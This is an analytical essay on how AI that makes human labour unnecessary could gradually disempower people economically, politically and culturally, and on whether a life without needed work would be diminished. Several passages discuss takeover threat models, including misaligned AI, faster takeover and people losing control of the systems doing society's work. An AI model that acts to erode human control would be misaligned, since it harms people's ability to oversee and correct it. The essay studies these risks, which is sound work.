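*Position*, a version of the paper that the same authors wrote for a machine-learning conference, makes the stronger claim that the fit between social systems and human interests "has been stable only because of the necessity of human participation". The argument does not require the word "only", but it does require that laws, habits and affection could not keep institutions serving human interests if those institutions stopped relying on people.

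### How the pressure fades

Producers follow spending. While the town's workers earned half of all income, local firms had to make many products that suited them. Once the workers' share had fallen to about 1%, firms could serve them badly and lose little revenue. This can happen even if no firm wants it, because each firm that keeps its staff loses business to rivals that replace theirs.

Culture has depended on people in a more basic way, because only people could practise it and pass it on. A creed that led all its followers to starve would die with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems will produce more and more of the art, argument and companionship that people now get from one another. If machines also become the main audience, an idea could spread widely without benefiting any human. This is the most speculative part of the argument. Culture's dependence on people also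 never reliably filtered out harmful practices, since smoking and duelling were both common for centuries despite killing people who took part in them.

The state needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would lose little revenue if its people were poor or uneducated. If machines also staffed its offices and fought its wars, it would have few practical reasons to consult its citizens. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them.

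Duvenaud also expects redundancy to make governments more repressive. Most people today have jobs and can't block roads all day, so a state can tolerate their protests. If 30% or 40% of the population had all day free, he thinks, a state that tolerated the same protests would collapse. It would also lose one reason for leaving people alone, which is that they need to move about freely to get to work. Wiblin pointed out a tension in this argument, since people who are losing their power seem to have enough of it to bring down a government. Duvenaud replied that their ability to disrupt is what provokes the crackdown. That holds only if the government can win, which requires police and soldiers who won't side with the crowd.

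### Why redistribution moves the problem

These failures can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and persuasion, and the looser rules that result let them replace more people.

Taxing the machines and paying everyone an income would give people enough money, but it would make them depend on the state just when the state needs them less. In the town, a 10% tax on the $300 million that compute earns would raise $30 million, or $300,000 for each of the 100 workers, which is ten times their wage. The workers used to get their income from employers who would have lost something by not paying them. Now most of it would come from a government that collects the same tax whether it pays them or not. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution shifts the burden from one system to another.

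Duvenaud adds that a fixed fund turns its recipients into rivals, because every payment to one person leaves less for the others. He compares them to baby birds cheeping for food. People who make their own living, by contrast, can succeed without leaving anyone else worse off. If everyone lived on the same fund, the government would have to decide whose way of life deserves support. He concedes that people could also campaign together for a larger fund.

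None of this proves that redistribution would fail. The workers could vote out a government that cut their payments, and if they owned some of the compute, they would not need the payments. But someone also has to enforce votes and property rights. A defender of redistribution therefore has to explain why people who would lose nothing by stopping the payments would continue them.

### Comfortable people without a say

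Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps far richer than today, but have less and less influence over society. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can no longer meet even basic needs such as food and shelter.

Duvenaud thinks the first could lead to the second. Goods and services would get cheaper and better, and most people might enjoy this for a long time. The danger would come when the machine economy had doubled enough times to make some basic resource, such as land or power, scarce again. If a family's income grows by 2% a year and the price of land by 5%, after 50 years the family can afford less than a quarter of the land it once could, even if everything in the shops has become almost free. People might also lose the moral argument for keeping their land. Duvenaud imagines a government that regards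 letting a few humans occupy an acre as decadent, because the same energy and sunlight could support millions of virtual beings with a better claim to sympathy.

Absolute disempowerment would destroy most of humanity's potential if it lasted. Kulveit and colleagues also make the more debatable claim that the comfortable version would be an "enormous loss of human potential".

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales draws a distinction that helps to test this view. He separates power *over* people, which is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power *to* do things, which is the capacity to act in a wide range of ways. Illegitimate power over somebody always disempowers that person, but more power to do things needn't disempower anyone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and her patients get more years in which to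 do things of their own. Likewise, people don't become less capable merely because machines become more capable. Bales is writing about AI systems that actively seize power, and he sets gradual routes aside, but the distinction applies to both.

Bales then separates three kinds of loss. *Domination* is subjection to illegitimate power, *incapacitation* is the loss of the ability to build a good life, and *disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. People who are comfortable but have no say have suffered disenfranchisement but not incapacitation, and they may be better able than we are to build good lives. They may also suffer domination, because on one view Bales discusses, the ability to control people is enough even if it is never used. On that view, a family living in luxury is dominated if it could be evicted tomorrow with no appeal.

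Bales describes an extreme case in which humans keep most of the Earth while AI systems build a civilisation out of the rest of the galaxy. He does not settle whether this amounts to disempowerment, because he finds it hard to separate the word from a judgement about how bad the outcome is. That judgement depends partly on whether the AI civilisation is morally desirable and whether morality is insatiable, meaning that it calls for as many resources as anyone can devote to it.

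Human disenfranchisement alone doesn't establish an enormous loss of potential, unless "human potential" simply means the things that humans get to decide. Suppose that humans keep only the Earth, while AI systems control the rest of a galaxy with a million times the Earth's resources. If value grows in proportion to the resources that go into good lives, and the AI systems do nothing worthwhile with theirs, all but about a millionth of the possible value is lost. If a few billion good lives on Earth already achieve most of what matters, the loss is small. If the AI civilisation is full of happy and admirable minds, there may be no loss at all, except in the view of someone with a special concern for humans.

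Wiblin suggested to Duvenaud that some things might be valuable whatever humans think of them, and that machines could pursue those things after humans had lost control. Duvenaud replied that it would be very surprising if a process that disempowered people also produced the future they would have wanted. If people keep control, they can still decide to create other kinds of minds. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay on the paper, likewise says that a good future outside human control is possible but very hard to bring about, especially if people lose control by accident.

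This claim is better than the original one because it allows that the future could go well without human control, yet still gives people a reason to keep control. How much expected value they would lose by giving it up depends on how well they would have used it. Humanity drifted into climate change and a nuclear arms race while it was fully in charge, so the comparison should not assume that people would use their control wisely.

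### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) gives an account related to the undirected drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that some people remain in charge. Drago and Laine argue that "powerful actors", meaning large organisations such as states and companies, look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten an organisation's hold on power, through votes or revolt. A government builds schools partly because educated citizens produce more that it can tax. A software firm does its engineers' laundry because they might otherwise leave for a competitor.

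Once AI can do all the work, the people at the top lose their financial incentive to invest in anyone else. Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because an oil state still needs some people to run its wells, offices and army, and because oil runs out.

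Drago and Laine also argue that a preference for human workers won't protect people. Most parents may always want a human teacher for their children, but the school still needs funding, and nobody powerful would gain by providing it. The parents' preference matters only as long as they have money. Drago and Laine suggest that much of the economy could eventually run in loops that include no ordinary consumers. For example, a data centre could buy electricity from a power company, which buys robots from a manufacturer, which rents compute from the data centre.

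Drago and Laine also worry that society would stop changing. Talent is hard to buy today because gifted people are rare and hard for outsiders to identify, and many care more about their own projects than about a salary. That gives talented people without capital a chance to defeat a rich company or overturn an accepted idea. But anyone with enough computer chips could copy an AI researcher and have it work on whatever they wanted. People with capital could then buy results directly, and newcomers would have no way to compete. The best case they see on this path is a society like a much richer and more static Norway, where everyone lives well and the powerful owe their position to relatives who once worked at companies like OpenAI.

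The two accounts describe different threats. Bales counts even the whims of a single human dictator as human influence over civilisation, so an all-powerful human elite would not disenfranchise humanity in his sense, although it would dominate nearly everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki note that their measure of human agency likewise does not record how people share influence among themselves. Whether rule by a few would destroy most of humanity's potential depends on what the rulers did with their power and whether anyone could ever replace them.

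Human elites might not stay in charge either. Duvenaud's example is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the new entrepreneurs, yet missed out on most of the wealth that industry created. Kings also went from absolute power to ceremonial roles. If owners of AI companies followed the same path, the intelligence curse would be a stage on the way to the wider loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear. But the analogy supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment. Duvenaud says the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer, and figurehead kings still had enough to live on. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting some small rent forever, but argues that they would be very vulnerable.

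### Labour as whatever people can withdraw

In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, Jess Whittlestone argues that job loss and threats to humanity's existence may be more closely related than they sound. If AI took over almost all human work, she argues, people could become so powerless that they no longer controlled the resources they need to survive. People on Twitter mocked Senator Richard Blumenthal for connecting the two dangers at a 2023 Senate hearing, where he suggested that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, may have had jobs in mind when he called superhuman intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

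Whittlestone's argument assumes that AI will do most cognitive tasks better than people, that firms will use it for most valuable work, and that people will fail to keep high-level control of the systems doing that work. She considers these assumptions debatable but reasonable. She concludes that a basic income addresses the wrong problem, because it gives people money to live on without settling how they would have any power. She would rather ask which jobs, perhaps in politics or infrastructure, people need to keep doing to retain important kinds of power.

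By that test, pay is a poor guide to which work matters. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on political power after AGI, compares what happens when different groups stop work. An economy halts without lorry drivers, and a government can fall if soldiers mutiny or the police stand aside, but little would change if every podcaster and personal chef stopped work. The essay accepts that everyone might find a job, perhaps a pleasant one, in care, teaching and the rest of Imas's relational sector, but argues that they would still be powerless.

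The essay offers a rough rule that a group has a say in politics if its members can coordinate and can threaten to use violence or stop working. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were scattered and illiterate, so they could seldom use their leverage. Soviet workers were literate and essential, but surveillance and censorship kept them from organising. AI could remove the leverage by doing the work and fighting the wars, and it could prevent coordination by watching everybody. The essay admits that the rule leaves out priests and others who have held power without working or fighting.

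Most people in rich countries work in services, so on this reasoning democracy should have weakened as they left the farms and factories. The essay responds that services make up about 80% of the French economy, yet strikes in the remaining 20% can still paralyse the country. On this account, office workers' power depends on the power of dockers and drivers. This may be true, but the essay concedes that it is hard to test, because a country would look fully free until machines took over the last of its essential physical work.

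Military service is a clearer case, and it has little to do with wages. Drago and Laine cite research linking the scarcity of bronze in the ancient world to rule by small warrior elites, since only a few fighters could have bronze weapons. Iron allowed much of the population to be armed, and power spread more widely. A state that could fight with machines alone would concentrate power again. Administrative work gives people similar leverage. A registrar who refuses to remove a minority from the electoral roll can delay an injustice, regardless of how much she contributes to national income.

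Some participation isn't labour, even if labour includes unpaid work. A woman who listens to a song produces nothing, but singers who need listeners have to please her. She loses that small influence if most listeners are machines. The argument therefore covers anything people can withdraw that others would miss, including labour, military service and attention. "Unnecessary" here has to mean unnecessary for society to function, whatever happens to wages.

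People can also hold a post without exercising its power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, argues that human workers will probably face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before they face it from AI alone. If those teams win business because they are faster, but their work reflects distorted judgements or values that the human members don't hold, important work can drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. On this account, deference to a machine is harmful only when it distorts what people believe, value or do. Duvenaud similarly expects politicians to rely on AI advisers because the advice is good, and thinks they may end up merely passing it on while still holding their seats.

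### Aligned AI, lasting institutions and public alarm

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while machines still depended on people, disempowerment would stop too. This possibility makes the outcome less certain, but it doesn't affect the claim about what would follow if people did become unnecessary.

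A deeper objection is that AI could represent people better than they represent themselves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the paper it responds to treats handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so a well-aligned AI, meaning one that reliably pursues the goals people give it, might increase their real control over events. Refusing to hand over decisions could therefore be a grave mistake. Bales illustrates legitimate power with a basketball coach, who tells the players what to do with their consent and for their good. An AI that governed in that way would hold power over people without disempowering them.

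Duvenaud replies that alignment doesn't remove the competition between people and organisations. Suppose two haulage firms each ask a perfectly loyal AI whether to replace their drivers. Each AI honestly and correctly advises its firm to do so, because the other firm will undercut it otherwise. The drivers may have a loyal AI of their own, but however well it negotiates, it has nothing to offer that the firms need. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would speak for people, but a delegate can only help its client make better use of leverage the client already has.

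The objection succeeds against that reply if "aligned" means loyal to humanity as a whole and the AI has enough authority to restrain firms and states. Such a system could stop the hauliers' race, but somebody would have to build it and give it that authority, and competing firms and governments have reasons to prefer systems that are loyal to them. The disagreement over alignment is therefore partly about which kind of AI people will get. Estimates of the risk also reflect this disagreement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a guess that disasters of this kind are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Duvenaud gives a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be gone by 2100, though he thinks the most likely course is some gradual disempowerment that ends in an alignment failure or a faster takeover. Both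 figures are personal judgements.

Another objection is that societies already support people whose work they don't need. Retired people in Western countries have no jobs, yet they are one of the most powerful political groups. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* explains this by saying that the people with the jobs and the guns don't want chaos. It ranks the persistence of such arrangements as the most likely reason its own prediction might fail. Institutions might likewise last after everyone has, in effect, retired.

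Drago and Laine answer that this arrangement would be fragile, with democracy surviving out of habit after its practical use had gone. The comparison with pensioners is also weaker than it looks. Pensioners have children who work, and every worker expects to grow old, so a large and necessary part of the population has an interest in treating them well. Once all human work was redundant, there would be no necessary workers to have that interest. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions have great inertia, but they think material incentives shape societies more in the long run.

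Still, people can design institutions with redundancy in mind, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend trying. Drago and Laine observe that computer code may determine what future armies are permitted to do, whereas human armies rely on social norms. They suggest this could tighten control, but the same code could make an army refuse to fire on its own citizens or to obey a president whom a court had removed. Whoever wrote and maintained the code would then hold the power that soldiers hold today. Such an arrangement would need safeguards that let many people inspect the code and prevent anyone from changing it secretly.

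The remaining objection is that people would notice gradual disempowerment happening. Almost nobody wants it, so it would be a slow failure of coordination. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerged. AI might even help by forecasting where a policy would lead and finding agreements that rival states could accept.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that each tool people might use would itself be under pressure. Voters could ask the state to protect jobs, but the companies that gain from automation would spend their growing wealth on influencing both policy and voters. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise human oversight and then find they can't deliver it without falling behind other countries. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) adds that the victims don't all suffer at once. Digital artists fought image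 generators largely alone, because people in other professions did not yet feel threatened and so had little reason to help. Drago and Laine have some hope for AI that improves coordination, but they expect AI to replace labour first.

These replies show that people can notice a problem without solving it, but not that they would fail to solve this one. Decades of warnings about climate change make the same point. Unions, electorates and armies still have the power to demand terms, and the other side would lose less by agreeing to keep human soldiers or share ownership of compute than it would from a general strike. The difficulty is timing. The town's workers could extract the most when a walkout would have halved the town's income, but their wages were secure then, so they had the least reason to consider one.

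## The view that a life without needed work is a diminished life

Some philosophers think people would lose something important if nobody needed their work, even if they kept their income and political influence. On this view, being useful to others is part of a good human life, and comfort can't replace it. The islanders who own their machines in equal shares would then be worse off than they look.

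Noonan (2019) argues in *The problem with “post-work”* that human beings are social animals who "need to be needed", and that they have met this need mainly through labour in the broadest sense, including giving birth, caring for children, growing food and building things. He accepts that a basic income would make people freer. But he thinks a life of pure leisure would leave them unable to care about or value anything, because nothing would depend on what they did.

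Other defences of work are less relevant to a post-labour economy. *Post-Work Socialism* (2022) points out that a basic income depends on somebody doing the necessary labour, and argues that people should share that labour and see it as part of their freedom. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to live off other people's work, but it doesn't apply once no necessary labour is left to share. Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, describes how some prominent economists have dropped their profession's traditional view of work as a mere cost and now defend it as a source of meaning. Much of the research these economists rely on concerns people who lost their jobs while most of their neighbours kept theirs.

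### Why necessity might be good for people

Other people's needs largely determine what work involves. A cleaner mops a floor because it is dirty, and she would probably not choose to spend the morning that way. Marx therefore placed true freedom beyond necessary labour, in activities that people pursue for their own sake. In *Good Work*, Tyssedal (2023) asks how anyone could genuinely want to work if work is like this.

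Tyssedal answers that people can value making a contribution, which takes more than caring about others. A cleaner who cared only about the people using the building would be just as pleased if the floor cleaned itself. To value her contribution, she must also value being the one who does something for them. Similarly, parents often want to look after their children themselves, and paying somebody else to do it well would not satisfy them.

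Tyssedal concludes only that valuing contribution makes work better in one way and may tip the balance in favour of work that is already fairly good. Tyssedal also treats the good life as depending on what each person cares about, so someone who doesn't value contributing would lose nothing of this kind.

Tyssedal adds that valuing contribution without caring about the people who benefit would be "contribution-fetishism". Having to care about them is a serious constraint in a post-labour economy. If a machine cures more patients than a doctor can, a doctor who cares about her patients has to welcome it. She can still miss her old role, but she can't consistently want it back if fewer patients would be cured.

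Jean-Philippe Deranty, a philosopher at Macquarie University in Sydney, is more concerned with what work does for society. Deranty (2024) argues in *The case for work* that the harms of present-day jobs are a reason to reform work, not to abandon it. In an interview with Farsight, *Why We Shouldn’t Wish Work Away*, he says that people have always come together because they needed one another to survive, and that work makes them cooperate with people they may dislike. For example, a Catholic bricklayer and a Protestant electrician have to agree on where the cables go. Deranty fears that if people no longer needed one another in this way, societies would unite on some other basis, probably one that depends on excluding outsiders.

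No society has ever lived without work, so history can't settle this. Work has also kept people apart. For much of the twentieth century, for example, South African mines reserved skilled jobs for white workers. Deranty accepts that work often comes with hierarchy, but he does identify something that a choir or a football club lacks. A singer who dislikes the new members can leave, whereas a bricklayer who walks off the site loses his wages. But if people put up with one another because they need wages, a generous basic income would weaken the bond long before machines could do all the work.

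*Post-work society as an oxymoron* (2021), an earlier article by Deranty, claims that human societies cannot do without work and should not want to. Only the second claim helps to show that a post-labour economy would be bad, because the first implies that such an economy will never arrive. But Deranty defines work so broadly that a society whose machines produced everything could still be full of it, which weakens the second claim. He told Farsight that gardening, music and chess can count as work if people are passionate about them and they fulfil real needs.

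### Would leisure survive the machines?

Defenders of post-work life usually reply that people would garden, study, cook and play. A critic of full automation can challenge two assumptions in this reply. The first is that work and non-work are separate, so people could give up work and keep everything else. The second is that the machines that replace work would leave non-work unchanged.

Many activities that people value grow out of work. Factories were often tedious, but they brought together the people who formed trade unions. The same activity can also be a chore or a pleasure, depending on why somebody does it. A parent who finds cooking a chore when tired can still enjoy cooking with friends. If a machine did all the cooking to spare people the chore, it might also end the pleasure.

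Academic research is a harder case for the optimist. AI could take over a historian's marking and paperwork, leaving her free to do research for its own sake, but similar systems could also write better papers than hers in a fraction of the time and review one another's papers. If she kept reading in the archives, she would rarely discover anything a machine had not already found, and few people would have a reason to read her work.

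Once automated cars are much safer than human drivers, governments may ban people from driving on public roads. Lorry drivers would then lose their jobs, and people who drive for pleasure would lose their pastime. Motor racing might also attract fewer recruits if hardly anyone learned to drive.

These examples refute both assumptions as general rules, but they don't show that people would have nothing worthwhile to do. Enthusiasts could still drive on private tracks, where they would endanger only people who had accepted the risk. The historian could still come to understand the French Revolution, even if she discovered nothing new. Other pastimes need enough enthusiasts to keep shops and teachers in business, which is possible even when machines do the job far better. People still knit by hand, for example, although William Lee invented a knitting machine in 1589. The pastimes most at risk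 are those whose point is to reach a result before anyone else.

### When the machine does the hard part

The Go player Lee Sedol had won 18 world titles when DeepMind's AI program AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in 2016. He retired three years later, saying he would not be at the top even if he became the number one. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, use his story to introduce the wider problem that people lose some of their claim to a result when machines do the difficult part of the job.

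Danaher and Nyholm say that how great an achievement is depends on four things:

- the value of the result;
- how far the person caused it by something other than luck;
- what it cost the person in effort, time or other commitment;
- whether the person acted voluntarily.

Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation can reduce the value of what people contribute, the effort or sacrifice this takes, and their causal role in the final result. They call the resulting loss an *achievement gap*. A person can cause a result without achieving it. A lottery winner, for example, caused her wealth by buying a ticket, but she didn't achieve it, because the rest was luck.

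How much of the achievement people lose depends on their remaining role. Engineers who design a car for robots to build keep much of it. Mechanics who maintain the robots are more like a touring musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't perform. Workers who assemble a car designed by an algorithm contribute even less of the thinking. Danaher and Nyholm's example of this role is an Amazon warehouse worker who collects orders along a route planned by a computer.

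Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that Danaher and Nyholm show only that some achievements may disappear. To show that work as a whole would offer fewer, they would need to argue that automation removes more opportunities for achievement than it creates. This objection is fair while people are still moving from old tasks to new ones, but it does not apply to a post-labour economy, where no needed tasks remain.

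People would then have to look for achievement outside work. Danaher and Nyholm suggest hobbies, sport, art and family projects, but they warn that automation could open similar gaps there. Their own account gives some reason to doubt this. They say that Lee's victories were neither good nor bad in themselves but still deserved praise for the qualities they revealed. An achievement therefore doesn't have to be something anybody needs. Their four conditions also don't require anyone to be the best. Winning a human Go tournament today takes as much skill and effort as it did before AlphaGo. People still compete for the world chess title, although a computer beat the champion in 1997. Lee lost the chance to be the strongest player, human or machine, but hardly anyone ever has that chance.

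Automation does threaten another kind of achievement, the kind that matters mainly for what it does for others. Danaher and Nyholm note that choosing an arbitrarily difficult method does not make an achievement greater. Suppose a biologist spends twenty years developing a vaccine that a machine could have designed in an afternoon. If she knew that, she wasted her time, and people may have died waiting. Machines could still leave achievements in which the activity itself is the point. A climber who ignores the cable car has not wasted her day, because she wanted to climb. Scripter cites a related idea from Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, the "striving gap", which arises when people can no longer rationally aim to bring about valuable results through their work.

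This is a real loss, though Danaher still welcomes the automation of work overall. His *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* argues that people could flourish without work.

### Income, structure, achievement and being needed

People who say that work gives life meaning often conflate four goods: an income, a day structured by fixed hours and familiar colleagues, the chance to do something difficult well, and being needed by people who rely on one's work. Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, separate income from the other benefits of work, but those benefits also need separating from one another.

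People can have each of these four goods without a job. A lottery winner has an income, a monk has a day structured by prayer, an amateur violinist who masters a hard sonata has achieved something, and a grandmother who looks after a toddler every Friday is needed. Most jobs supply several of these goods at once, so a person who is miserable after losing a job may not know which good she misses most.

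A worker can also lose some of the goods of work while keeping the job. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* describes a software engineer whose colleagues keep asking why he doesn't just give a hard problem to Claude, an AI model that usually solves it within minutes. He doesn't mind that the machine found the answer, but it bothers him that his colleagues no longer see him as an authority and that he now feels more or less replaceable, which a basic income would not change.

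If labour became unnecessary, governments could replace people's incomes, and clubs, schools and hobbies could provide structure and many kinds of achievement, but none of these would make people's work needed again. The view that a life without needed work is diminished therefore depends mainly on the value of being needed.

But people can still be needed when their work is not. A commuter needs the bus to arrive and may not care who or what drives it. A child needs her father himself, and would still want him if a machine cooked better and read bedtime stories more expressively. Friends are hard to replace for the same reason, since nobody ends a friendship because they have met someone funnier. An amateur football team with ten players needs an eleventh, and a robot that scored from every kick would spoil the game they wanted to play.

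Noonan counts caring for people as labour, so all labour in his sense could become unnecessary only if machines replaced parents both in cooking meals and in their children's affections. That is far more extreme than an economy that can run without human workers. Yet when Noonan describes what people would lose, he mostly mentions professionals such as architects, carpenters, doctors and professors. Their families and friends could still need them even if their patients and clients no longer did.

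The distinction doesn't remove the whole problem, because work makes people matter to strangers. A widower without children may have few friends but drive forty pupils to school every morning, and their parents would notice if he didn't turn up. If the bus drove itself, perhaps nobody would notice his absence. Close relationships could suffer too, since people often become friends by helping each other move house or minding each other's children. If only a little needed work remained, people might compete for it. *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, by Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, treats the future distribution of work's benefits and burdens as a question of justice.

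### From a diminished life to a diminished future

None of this implies that humanity would lose most of its long-term potential. For that to follow, people would have to be unable to find purpose in activities that nobody needs, the loss would have to outweigh what a post-labour economy could add in health, free time and knowledge, and later generations would have to be unable to adapt.

Of these writers, Noonan comes closest to defending the claim about purpose. He calls leisure a necessary respite from the hard work of living, which suggests that leisure might lose its appeal if people had nothing to rest from. That is possible, but he offers no evidence that an amateur violinist's pleasure depends on having done something useful that day. Tyssedal says only that contributing may be part of the best life for people who value it. Danaher and Nyholm think people may be able to find achievement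 outside work, and Deranty would count many such activities as work.

None of them tries to show that the loss outweighs the gains. Noonan asks whether people want machines to nurse them and expects them to say no. If the machines halved the number of deaths, many patients would surely say yes. Suppose that being needed makes up 30% of the value of an average life, and that better health and more free time raise the value of everything else by a fifth. A life worth 100 before would be worth 84 afterwards (70 × 1.2), a loss of 16%. With the same gains and the same number of lives, being needed would have to make up more than 58% of a life's value for the loss to reach 50%, the lower of the thresholds Greaves suggests for an existential catastrophe. Danaher and Nyholm make the much weaker claim that a life without achievement is impoverished compared with a life that has it.

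It is also unclear whether later generations could adapt. Deranty expects people to be deeply unhappy if work disappears soon, but he allows that centuries from now they might live entirely for leisure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* describes many present-day societies as arguably "employment-centred", because they expect adults to build their lives around work. People who grew up with that expectation may suffer when work disappears, but their great-grandchildren might never have that expectation. Similarly, Lee built his career before machines could beat him, whereas a child who takes up Go today knows from the start that they can.

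Noonan could reply that people can be content and still be missing something valuable. People who had never heard music would not miss it, but their lives would be poorer. This reply is reasonable, but it works only if being needed is valuable whether or not anyone cares about it. Tyssedal's argument can't support that claim, because it bases the value of contributing on what people themselves want from life.

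If later generations came to miss needed work, they might be able to bring some of it back. Amish communities in North America already restrict the machines their members may use, partly so that neighbours will go on depending on one another. When a barn burns down, the owner needs dozens of people to help him rebuild it. A post-labour society could adopt similar rules, but its members would know they could end the need at any time by switching the machines back on. Some would find the work pointless for that reason, and few would refuse a machine's help when a child was seriously ill. Still, people can need one another under rules they choose to keep, as footballers need their team-mates even though they could pick up the ball and carry it into the goal.

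## The view that freedom from necessary work improves humanity's prospects

The opposite view is that necessary work is mostly a burden. People work to get food, shelter and safety, and if machines could supply these, people would have more time for what they value for its own sake. Humanity's prospects would improve once nobody needed human labour, provided people learned how to use their freedom.

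### Leisure as the purpose of work

Aristotle wrote in *Politics* that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves. He was explaining why households kept slaves, not predicting that such tools would exist. He also believed that some people were slaves by nature and better off with a master, so these tools would have removed only one of his reasons for slavery.

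Noonan treats leisure as a rest from the work of living, but Aristotle thought leisure better than occupation and wrote in the *Ethics* that people are busy so that they can have leisure. A surgeon mends a dancer's knee so that she can dance. If every activity mattered only because it helped with another, it would be hard to explain why any of them was worth doing. Aristotle didn't think leisure was easy, either. Masters who left their households to stewards spent their time on philosophy or politics, and he criticised people who showed excellent qualities in war but were "no better than slaves" in peace and leisure.

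In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during a world depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high a century later. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they satisfy only by rising above their neighbours. He thought relative needs might have no limit, but that people could satisfy the absolute ones and then turn to other things. Humanity would then face its "permanent problem" of how to live well without having to struggle to survive.

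Keynes welcomed this change but also dreaded it. He thought people had evolved to solve the economic problem, and that most of the rich who had already escaped it had failed to find a good use for their freedom. He expected others to do better with experience, and suggested a fifteen-hour week so that everyone could share the remaining work. He also doubted that purposeful people deserved so much admiration. He joked that a man who cares only about distant results doesn't love his cat, only its kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens. This is a fair reply to anyone who ranks useful lives above enjoyable ones, since being useful is pointless unless somebody eventually gets something they value for itself.

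The fifteen-hour week that Keynes predicted has not arrived. Nick Bostrom, interviewed in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), guesses that people work about 25% less than in Keynes's day. He says they took most of their gains as extra consumption, much of it meant to outdo one another. Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost* instead blames the well-off, who it says captured most of the productivity gains after working hours stopped falling in the 1980s.

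Neither explanation would keep people at work in a post-labour economy. Two billionaires who each want the world's longest yacht can never both be satisfied, but machines could build both yachts. Keynes's failed forecast still matters because he expected the change to come gradually and wanted people to practise the arts of life in the meantime. If working hours stay long until machines can do everything, most workers will have had very little practice.

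### From shallow to deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if humanity had developed superintelligent AI safely, used it well, and could reshape human nature at will. He calls this condition "post-instrumental" because nobody would need human effort for any practical purpose.

In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains the book's distinction between two kinds of redundancy. *Shallow redundancy* is the loss of jobs, which Bostrom regards as the easier problem. His remedy is a leisure culture that would teach people to enjoy things like art, sport, nature and conversation, and to develop their abilities without an employer. *Deep redundancy* extends to private life, where the things people do for themselves also no longer serve a practical purpose.

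The blogger Daniel Smith uses Bill Gates to illustrate the difference between not needing a job and deep redundancy. Gates doesn't have to work, but he still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. Under deep redundancy, tiny machines could keep him fit while he slept. He would also have no practical reason to study French, because an AI could edit the language into his brain.

Parenting is the most disturbing case. In a passage quoted in The Independent, Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent AI could be such a good substitute parent that people would be "slightly harming" their children by looking after them personally. A father who loves his daughter would then have a reason to hand her over to the machine, but she would still want her own father, even if the substitute were perfect. The newspaper mentions a similar exception, a child's drawing that her parents treasure because she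 drew it.

Deep redundancy goes far beyond a post-labour economy, because people would no longer need effort even to learn skills. Machines could run every farm and hospital long before anyone could learn French overnight. If people could live well under deep redundancy, they could also live well in an ordinary post-labour economy, where playing the piano would still take practice.

### What Bostrom thinks would survive

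Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that ending the world's present miseries might be reason enough to want such a future. He then added positive goods one at a time, starting with pleasure. He thinks people dismiss it too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. Pleasure becomes more attractive when it comes from something worth attending to, such as beauty, truth or goodness.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes Bostrom's argument that people with very long lives might not run out of things to appreciate, because some pleasures are renewable. A person may exhaust what Shakespeare can teach her after some decades, but her 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one she drank a century earlier.

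These goods could all be passive, so Bostrom adds what he calls *artificial purpose*. A golfer could carry the ball to each hole, but her aim is to get it there with a club. People under deep redundancy could likewise choose goals that rule out asking a machine for help.

He also thinks that some purposes would remain without anybody inventing them. If a bride wants her brother to write his own speech for her wedding, and he cares about her wishes, he has to write it himself, even though an AI might write a funnier one. Traditions can work in the same way, because a family that left its rituals to robots would no longer be keeping them, even if the robots performed them perfectly.

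Bostrom finally suggests that people now overlook many "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are there all day but can't be seen until the sun goes down. He thinks the needs of people who are hungry or in pain rightly take priority, but quiet values could matter more once nobody is in need.

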